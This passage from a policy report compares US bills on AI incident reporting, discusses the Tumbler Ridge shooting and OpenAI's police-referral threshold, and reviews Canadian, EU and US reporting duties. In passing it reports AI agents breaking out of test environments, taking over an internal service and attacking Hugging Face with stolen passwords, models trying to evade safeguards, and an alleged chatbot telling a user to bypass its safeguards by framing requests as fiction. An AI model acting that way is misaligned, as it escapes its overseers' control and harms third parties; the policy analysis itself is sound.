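Only Congress can turn the demand into a general legal duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

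| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that the Commerce Secretary designates as risky | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Attempts by a model to evade control or deceive people; theft of weights, or a credible attempt; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Breach of the weights; loss of control; deception that shows increased catastrophic risk; harm from a catastrophic risk |
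| Deadline | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief, and sooner for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risks of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The Commerce Secretary, who informs congressional leaders within 48 hours of urgent reports and 30 days of others | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in; the police for the 24-hour reports |
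| Contents | What happened, when the developer discovered it, suspected causes and possible consequences | Date of the incident, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use |
| Records to keep | None | Text redacted from published documents, for 5 years; audit reports, for as long as a model is in use plus 5 years |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |

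The FRONTIER Act copies the four categories in the state laws but drops the injury requirement for two of them, breaches of model weights and loss of control. A company would have to report the theft of its best model even if nobody was hurt.

The change could have mattered in July. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on July 5 counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Under Moran's bill, it would have been due by July 12, during the attack. However, the FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that agents still inside its own network were under its control. For the earlier report to help, officials would also have needed to understand it and act within three days.

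Moran's bill goes further in covering what a model can do. A developer would have to report a model that could greatly help people attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons, even if nobody had used it for that. The bill also covers a model that shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

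Its near-miss rule covers only cases in which something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. For example, if a customer gets a model's help with a pathogen but gives up because he lacks laboratory skills, the developer has to report it. The developer would not have to report the attempt if its classifier had blocked him. This keeps the number of reports down and directs attention to safeguards that failed. However, the government could not calculate a failure rate, because it would not learn how often safeguards work.

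The bills also require different dates. Moran's bill requires the date an incident was discovered, while the FRONTIER Act requires the date it occurred. Officials need both dates to distinguish slow detection from slow reporting.

Daily penalties would make delay much more expensive than in California. Suppose a company reports an incident 30 days after learning of it, about as long as OpenAI waited to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would be 27 days late and the maximum penalty would be $27 million. Under Moran's bill, it would be 23 days late and the maximum would be $46 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

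Moran's bill would let the Commerce Secretary inspect records, subpoena witnesses and order a company to produce documents it had left out. The FRONTIER Act would not give comparable powers to the officer who receives incident reports. Instead, large developers would have to give auditors access to their records for a yearly audit, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed organization to assess them continuously. The act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

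Neither duty would take effect immediately. Moran's bill gives the Secretary 180 days to decide which models it covers, and the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to set up a reporting channel.

Neither bill requires a company to tell the victim, although both the White House and OpenAI want victims told. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for the kind of written notice it had proposed to California, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

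### The price in state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, which the bill cut to 72 hours. The bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could still report through the bill's confidential channel, which is open to the public, but the bill would not stop a company from firing them for doing so.

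Both texts would override state laws. For three years, the June draft would have overridden laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

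Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. TNW reported that this draft would override some state laws too, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that clause after safety advocates objected.

| Text | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No general ban on state duties, but states could not release the reports or use them to regulate the developer | Introduced June 25, 2026 |
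| Great American AI Act | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Discussion draft of June 2026; its frontier-safety core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Bars new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Overrides some state laws | Circulated privately; Anthropic is revising it |

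For incident reporting alone, the FRONTIER Act looks like a good trade. It covers more incidents than the state laws, matches New York's deadline and has heavier penalties. But states could no longer fill the gaps left by Congress. California, for example, probably could not adopt OpenAI's proposal for written notice to victims, and a state that required developers to keep logs for incident reports would risk a lawsuit. The ban on state duties also does not depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal reporting duty, the ban could remain and nobody would have to report.

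Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate in September to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. They complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Developers would still face several sets of rules under this approach, though a strong federal minimum would give states less reason to add their own.

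None of these texts has become law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, shows the bill still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. On November 19, three other House members outlined another bill, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

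### Researchers' proposals

In its September brief, GovAI made seven recommendations for state and EU reporting rules. The recommendations are also useful for assessing the two House bills.

| Recommendation | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cover near misses | Only if luck prevented the harm | Partly, since loss of control counts without harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Yes, except for most behavior that a test was designed to elicit | Yes, except for deception that a test was designed to elicit |
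| Require independent investigations of serious cases | No, though Commerce may investigate violations | No, though outside auditors review large developers |
| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | No | No |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | No | Only audit reports and redacted text |
| Pilot safe harbors | Yes, as a permanent rule | No |
| Require fixes and share lessons | Updates on what the developer is doing to reduce the risk | Yearly anonymized totals from 2028 |

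The bills best address the first two recommendations, which cover what a company must report, and do much less about what happens after a report.

One argument for independent investigations is that OpenAI had a large say in the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry. An investigator with legal powers could have gone back to the first signs in late May. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organizations might do this work, although the developer would choose and hire them.

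An investigating body also needs a secure legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks, but no statute required it to exist. In January 2025 the department dissolved the board while it was investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone networks. A body created by the Super Intelligence Force could be dissolved just as easily.

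Attribution means being able to tell whose agent did something, which neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could do at first. One remedy would be an identifying label on everything an agent sends to an outside website. That would have helped the police, because the model in that case was apparently not trying to hide. It would help less against agents that use stolen passwords, as OpenAI's did, because they might also remove their labels. Website owners would then need the developer's logs, so attribution depends partly on what developers have to preserve.

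GovAI's last recommendation is that developers plan how they will fix failures, that someone check that they do, and that the whole industry learn the lessons. Rival developers cannot learn them from yearly totals, because they need to know how the agents got out of their test environment. The federal practices of October open channels to NIST and its partner agencies, which could pass on the technical lesson without naming the company, but participation is voluntary.

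*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, and models its rules on existing ones in such sectors. A provider would prepare a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. After release, the provider would have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help revise the provider's safety and security procedures.

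The agency's role in making changes gives the proposal an advantage over both House bills, which concentrate on collecting reports. But the proposal covers incidents only after a system's release, so a law based on it would have missed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's visa applications, which both happened during testing. The events of 2026 make GovAI's recommendation to cover training, evaluation and internal use look essential, though in early 2025 it was reasonable to expect the danger to begin at release.

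### Too many reports, or too little in them

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that broad disclosure mandates can burden companies without producing useful information. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he recommends focusing on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities.

His warning applies most clearly to Moran's bill, which covers any behavior in which a model tries to get around safeguards, outside certain tests. Agents do this often, and METR documented dozens of cases across the major companies. Read literally, the bill could require a separate report whenever an agent tries to get past a minor restriction during ordinary office work, and an official with 5,000 of these reports could easily overlook the one from July 5. But the bill also tells the Secretary to limit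 "undue reporting burden", so a regulation could let developers report minor cases together once a month.

The FRONTIER Act would produce fewer reports, but each would have to contain little more than a date and a reason. The Under Secretary may require more detail by regulation, but does not have to.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes a compromise. Reports would be compulsory for deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This would address much of Thierer's concern. But none of the known break-ins of 2026 killed anyone, disrupted critical infrastructure or involved such materials, so reporting them would have been voluntary. The threshold for compulsory reports is therefore too high for a law meant to give early warning.

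### Should a report protect the company that files it?

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor wants the same information. Thierer also thinks reporting could lead to lawsuits, and doubts that a policy with this effect would be adopted.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that a well-designed reporting system would lower a company's legal risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and it has evidence of this if it reported its incidents, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements. Her argument works for a careful company, but it offers little to one whose report would show that staff ignored three alerts, which is the kind of report a regulator most needs to see.

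Moran's bill is meant to encourage such reports without excusing the conduct. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, though they could use it to prevent harm and to enforce the reporting duty. The company would still be liable for the incident if other evidence proved the case.

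Suppose an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers and the agent's developer reports this to the Commerce Secretary. If the clinic sues, it cannot obtain the report or drafts of it, but it can still ask for the agent's logs and for messages engineers wrote at the time.

The restriction on regulators is harder to defend. One purpose of incident reports is to show lawmakers where new rules are needed. If Commerce learned from five reports that a company kept leaving the same flaw in its test environments, Commerce could respond to the immediate danger, but the company could challenge any lasting requirement based on those reports. A narrower shield could keep the reports out of court and still let regulators use them to write industry-wide rules.

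Some protection is probably justified, at least for prompt and complete reports. One argument against any protection is that a penalty for not reporting already gives companies a reason to report. But the penalty works only if the government can discover what went unreported, and the developer holds most of the evidence. GovAI's suggested pilot would let the government check whether companies report more when they have protection.

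Any such protection depends on the logs being kept. Moran's bill would bar the clinic from using the report on the understanding that the clinic can prove its case from other records, but the bill does not require the developer to keep any. If the developer deletes the agent's logs on its usual schedule before the clinic sues, the report may be the best remaining account of the break-in, and the clinic could not use it.

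## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to police

The state laws and the bills before Congress deal mainly with what AI models do and barely address users who describe violence to a chatbot and later commit it. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

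### What OpenAI and the police have confirmed

The fullest description comes from OpenAI itself, in a February 26 letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to the letter, an automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the user to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not call the police, because it did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that its test for a referral required.

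The shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, had also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then gave the details to the police.

Van Rootselaar first killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), by The Canadian Press. About two dozen other people were injured, OPB reports. Van Rootselaar then shot herself.

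The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June, 225 to 254 days before the attack, depending on the exact date. It could still reassess the account in February, so it must have kept some record of it for more than seven months.

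OpenAI has also confirmed that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities in 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the details of that discussion, but other outlets relay them differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed calling the police and management decided against it. According to Fortune (2026), the employees made that decision themselves. A protected channel to a regulator might have helped if managers overruled their staff, but if the staff agreed with the decision, the problem was more likely the test they had to apply.

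Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April.

### What lawsuits and press reports allege

Victims and their families have sued OpenAI. One of the April lawsuits alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", OPB reports. The word "planning" matters because OpenAI's defense is that it saw no credible and imminent planning. But the phrase could be the classifier's label for every chat of this kind, and would then show little about what this user wrote. The full chats would show whether the user was planning violence. More lawsuits followed around the start of September, alleging that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it would engage with the litigation in good faith.

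Press reports contain more serious allegations about ChatGPT's role. *Mother Jones*, a US magazine, reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another report, from November, alleging that the chatbot also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting.

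If these accounts are accurate, the case involves a product failure as well as misuse by a customer. The dates of the chats would then matter, because in June OpenAI's reviewers saw or could have seen any chats from before the ban. If the chats took place on the second account after the ban, OpenAI's monitoring missed a user the company had already judged dangerous enough to remove.

### OpenAI's threshold, before and after

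When the case became public, OpenAI said its threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Gizmodo had earlier described a similar test, an imminent threat to others.

The word "imminent" in the rule may explain the outcome. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer in June 2025 could have applied the rule correctly and still decided not to report the case to police, in which case better training for reviewers would not have helped.

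O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers now take into account that someone planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

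The policy OpenAI published on April 28, 2026, still requires an "imminent and credible risk", though it now refers to "harm" rather than "serious physical harm". The standard reads much as before, so OpenAI has mostly relaxed the evidence it requires. Outsiders can't tell from this wording which cases now qualify, and the only known example is the one OpenAI gave.

It is also unclear when the rule changed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the looser rule was in force by, say, December 2025, OpenAI had a record of Van Rootselaar's account, which would have met that rule, but did not apply the rule to it before the shooting.

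Solomon seems to have seen this gap. In March he asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI would not comment on the request, but Solomon said Altman had told him that reassessments were under way, The Logic reported. Solomon also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols. Providers should probably do a recheck like this whenever they lower their threshold, which they can do only if they have kept the flagged chats.

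### How many users does OpenAI refer?

O'Leary promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. OpenAI's statistics page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no figure for these reports. For January to June 2026, it lists 620 government requests for account data other than content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. It also lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, which US law requires companies to make.

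The emergency requests are the closest thing to a count of violent threats, but they cover cases in which an agency already knows of a danger and asks OpenAI for data. Under the policy that OpenAI (2025) adopted for 2026, the company may answer without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. These numbers do not show how many violent users the company referred to the police on its own initiative.

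Google's and Meta's policies are broader on paper than OpenAI's because neither requires the danger to be imminent. Google's policy on government requests allows it to give an agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and mentions school shootings as an example. Meta's community standards commit it to working with the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. But Google's policy only permits disclosure, and both companies wrote these rules for older services such as email and social networks. Z.ai's 24-hour protocol for contacting the government seems meant for larger threats than a lone user with a gun.

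### What Canada's bill would require

In February, Solomon raised the threat of a law that would force AI companies to report to the police, and said it would not stifle innovation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The government's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on June 10. It would set up a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services, but the duties it spells out for chatbot companies do not include notifying the police.

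Section 17 instead directs the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The June 2025 account would probably have met this threshold, which is far lower than OpenAI's requirement of an imminent and credible risk. The commission could still recommend reporting only some of these cases, and the bill does not require anyone to follow the guidelines.

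The government could later try to use section 52 to impose a binding duty to call the police. That section would require chatbot companies to carry out any measures that the regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. A company would object that Parliament had dealt with the police in section 17 and chosen guidelines instead of a binding duty.

The bill does require a chatbot to break off immediately if a user expresses such an intention, or talks of suicide or self-harm, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This could help someone in distress, but a user set on an attack can ignore the referral.

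Section 58 would require every regulated chatbot company to file a safety plan that gives its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, along with the number of notifications it has made, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation, but it would normally include the number of notifications, which OpenAI has not published.

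The number of police notifications would be hard to interpret alone. A company that notifies the police 40 times in a year refers 80% of the cases its staff examine closely if there are 50 of them, but less than 1% if there are 5,000. The bill does not require companies to report how many cases staff considered but did not refer, as happened with Van Rootselaar's.

The logging rules are also weaker for chatbots than for social media. A social media company that takes down content inciting violence would have to preserve it, with related data, for one year. Under that rule, a post from June 2025 would have been kept until after the shooting. Chatbot companies would have to keep only the records needed to judge whether they comply with the bill, subject to the regulations. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search for harmful content, so a company that monitored less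 would have less to report.

An employee who disagreed with a decision like OpenAI's could write to the commission about how their company carries out its duties, and could ask the commission to keep their name confidential.

Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for the most serious offenses could reach C$20 million or 5%, according to DLA Piper (2026). They would apply to a company that failed to file its safety plan, but not to one that filed the plan, read the guidelines and decided not to call the police.

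The bill is still in committee. On December 5, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The regulator would then take about 18 months to set up, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) quotes an opposition member of Parliament who said the government's own estimate was 12 to 18 months or more before the regulator could issue guidance. If the bill became law in March 2027, the guidelines might arrive around September 2028, 31 months after the shooting.

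Some critics think the bill already goes too far. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece, warns that the bill will expose users' chats to police review and make users censor themselves. The bill only requires a company to describe whatever criteria it has for reporting users to police. But after a case like this one, a company that must publish its number of police reports will feel pressure to make more of them. The government accepts that privacy is at stake. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights involved.

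### British Columbia's demands

The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for the interactions its applications had with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, The Canadian Press reported on October 30.

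The order may not explain the decision not to call the police, which is what most people want to know about the case. The office is investigating whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its responses, "including the potential for responses to influence behaviour", which bears more on the *Mother Jones* allegations. Even so, the dispute shows how little an outside body can find out quickly. Eight people died in the case, and eight months after its first request the regulator still did not have the documents.

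The provincial government has said it is pursuing its own legal options against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies are clearly accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies equally to technology companies, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), by The Canadian Press. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks the Code needs no change. He expects Bill C-34 to make cases against AI companies easier to argue because it would set out what they are responsible for. The bill would help less with claims that a company failed to warn the police than with claims that a chatbot encouraged violence, because it leaves the decision to warn to the company.

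### The European duty on hosting services

The European Union already has a binding reporting rule in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online services. The rule applies to hosting services, which store information provided by users at the users' request. A hosting service that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them the relevant information it has. This applies whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely. If the service cannot tell which country is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is established or Europol, the EU's police agency.

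It is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The model writes the replies, so users haven't provided them, but users do write the prompts, which is where a threat to shoot someone would appear. The provider stores those prompts in a history that users can reopen, which looks a good deal like hosting.

OpenAI's filings make it harder for the company to claim that the act's hosting rules don't apply to ChatGPT. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it reports on, and describes how the company handles notices of illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. But the letter also covers clearer examples of hosting, such as OpenAI's developer forum, and doesn't mention Article 18, so a court might not treat it as an admission.

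The meaning of "aware" is also unclear. If a classifier flags a chat and no employee reads it, the company can argue that it was never aware. This reading would leave out most flags and reward companies for hiring few reviewers.

Article 18 could not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because the act protects users in the EU. A similar Canadian rule might have helped, because employees who debate whether to call the police presumably suspect something, and Article 18 does not require the danger to be imminent. OpenAI could have argued that violent fantasies did not make a crime likely.

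| Rule | When the company tells the police | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy in June 2025 | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | No, the company's own rule |
| OpenAI's policy since April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user names no target, means or time | No, the company's own rule |
| Canada's Bill C-34, section 17 | Cases that the guidelines pick out, among those with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No, and not yet law |
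| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime that threatens life or safety | Yes, if a chatbot counts as hosting |
| China's Interim Measures, Article 14 | Any illegal activity by a customer that the provider discovers | Yes |

### What a lower threshold would cost

An example with invented numbers shows what would be involved if companies responded to a case like this by reporting far more users.

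Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, plans serious violence in a given year. A classifier that catches 90% of them would flag 900. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, that adds about a million people. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be right, so sending the flags straight to the police would be useless.

Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. Suppose they keep 80% of the true cases and 0.5% of the false ones. The company reports 720 planners and about 5,000 other people, so roughly one report in eight is right. It misses 280 planners, 100 overlooked by the classifier and 180 dismissed by the reviewers. At five minutes a chat, the review takes about 83,000 hours, the work of some 46 full-time employees, which a large company could easily afford.

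The company can move its threshold by telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient. The middle row below is the case just described.

| Review | True cases kept | False cases kept | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.05% | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.5% | 720 | 5,000 | 13% |
| Lenient | 95% | 2% | 855 | 20,000 | 4% |

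Moving from strict to middle review catches 270 more planners but adds 4,500 wrong reports, about 17 for each additional planner caught. Moving from middle to lenient review catches another 135 but adds 15,000 wrong reports, or 111 for each. The first step looks worth taking if most wrong reports end in a phone call or a short visit. The second is much harder to defend, because some of those 15,000 reports would bring armed officers to the door of a frightened or unwell person who had done nothing.

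The police workload also matters. If 2% of the users live in Canada, the RCMP would receive about 114 reports a year under middle review, 14 of them correct. That is about two a week, which officers could investigate with some care. Under lenient review, they would receive 417, 17 of them correct, and officers who find nothing 24 times out of 25 may start to treat the reports as routine.

These results depend on how rare planners are, which nobody knows. If one user in 100,000 were planning violence, 7,200 of the 12,200 reports from middle review would be correct, and a lenient rule would look much better. If it were one in 10 million, only 72 of 5,072 reports would be correct. The example also overstates the system's performance by treating every planner as equally easy to spot. Planners who write least about their plans are probably the hardest for both the classifier and the reviewers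 to identify.

A better classifier would do more good than a lower threshold. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of users instead of 0.1%, middle review would still catch 720 planners but would report only about 500 other people, and 59% of the reports would be correct. The remaining false flags might be harder to tell from real ones, which would make the gain somewhat smaller.

The table leaves out people who change their behavior because of the policy. Suppose a million users talk to the chatbot about violent thoughts they will never act on, and 5% of them, or 50,000 people, stop when they learn that the company may call the police. If one in 500 of those people went on to plan violence because they had no one to talk to, there would be 100 new planners, which would offset most of the 135 that lenient review adds. A classifier also couldn't detect their plans, because they would no longer be typing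 them into the chatbot.

The loss is smaller if talking to a chatbot does not help such people. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told The Canadian Press that chatbots tend to affirm whatever the user says, which can be dangerous for people with delusions. If *Mother Jones* is right about Van Rootselaar's chats, she would have been better off without them. The case for a low threshold depends partly on how many users chatbots calm and how many they encourage, which nobody has measured.

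A company has options short of calling the police. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user seemed to need support, and Bill C-34 relies on crisis services. In the example, a company could report the 950 people who pass strict review to the police and steer the other 19,905, who pass only lenient review, toward a crisis worker. That would spare most of these people a police visit, but it would also leave 405 planners with crisis workers, who have no power to search a house for guns.

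## Compulsory reports of child sexual abuse material

Companies in the United States must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know about it, whereas OpenAI could choose whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code has imposed this duty since 2008. It covers email, storage and social media services, and both Amazon and xAI acknowledge that they have obligations under it. The law is a working example of compulsory reporting of flagged misuse, and the number of reports from each company is public.

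### What a provider must report

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a provider to report once it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation of certain laws. Originally these were mainly the laws against making, sharing and possessing CSAM. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, added child sex trafficking and online enticement of children. The provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible", with no deadline in hours or days. If a CSAM offense is only planned or imminent, the provider may report it but does not have to.

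Reports go to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a private nonprofit, reviews them and makes them available to the police. The statute lists what a useful report would contain: the user's identity and internet address, the time and method of the upload, a location, the files themselves and the complete communication. But providers include these at their "sole discretion", a phrase that Congress added in 2018, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A provider could probably comply by reporting little more than its contact details and the fact that it had found an illegal image.

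After filing a report, the provider must keep its contents for one year, along with other reasonably accessible files that provide context about the reported material or person. Before the REPORT Act, the period was 90 days, so a provider could have deleted the evidence before a busy police unit opened the file. The requirement does not cover logs that never lead to a report.

A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and willfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. The earlier limits were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* protects companies from most claims over the reports they file, unless they commit misconduct. A cautious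 company will therefore report too much, since it risks a large fine for a missing report and a mistaken one usually costs it nothing.

### Why the law does not require searches

The statute requires providers to report illegal material, but it expressly does not require them to monitor their users or to "search, screen, or scan" for it. A company that never looks will seldom have anything to report. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 filed a report in 2025. The other companies may have had no such material on their services, or they may not have looked for it.

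The Fourth Amendment is a reason to leave searching voluntary. It restricts searches by the government, but not by a private company acting for its own reasons. If a law forced Google to scan its customers' files, a court might treat Google as an agent of the government. Its scans could then require warrants, which the police cannot get for millions of people nobody suspects. Judges could exclude evidence from warrantless scans, which could make offenders harder to convict.

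Courts have generally accepted voluntary scanning. *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment* (Phoebus, 2026), an outline for defense lawyers, lists rulings from at least four federal appeals courts that a company does not become a government agent just because it shares the government's interest in removing CSAM. In a case about the messaging app Kik, a federal appeals court found the company's scanning private but treated NCMEC as a governmental entity (Mondaq, *Second Circuit clarifies that independent actions taken by ECSPs*). If NCMEC told a company to run a particular search, a defendant could therefore argue that the government had ordered it.

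Whether the police need a warrant to open a reported file can also depend on whether an employee has viewed it. A 1984 Supreme Court decision lets the police repeat a private search without a warrant if they learn nothing new, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s interpretation of private search exception to the Fourth Amendment*. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported email attachments that none of its employees had opened, and an officer opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled that this violated the user's rights. In a Wisconsin case published by FindLaw, the state's supreme court upheld a police search of flagged files that a Google employee had already viewed.

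The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* notes that the Ninth Circuit's ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts. If an AI provider forwards flagged material that no one has reviewed, police in some states may therefore need a warrant to open it. The provider cannot solve this through its terms of service. According to ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), another appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment still limits the government's access even if users have agreed to let the company scan their content.

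### User conduct and training data

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and linked 1.5 million of them to generative AI. Most of those linked reports were unrelated to anyone's use of a chatbot.

Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items before using them to train its models. It removed 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM and reported them all. Its staff later reviewed them and confirmed only 4,376. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

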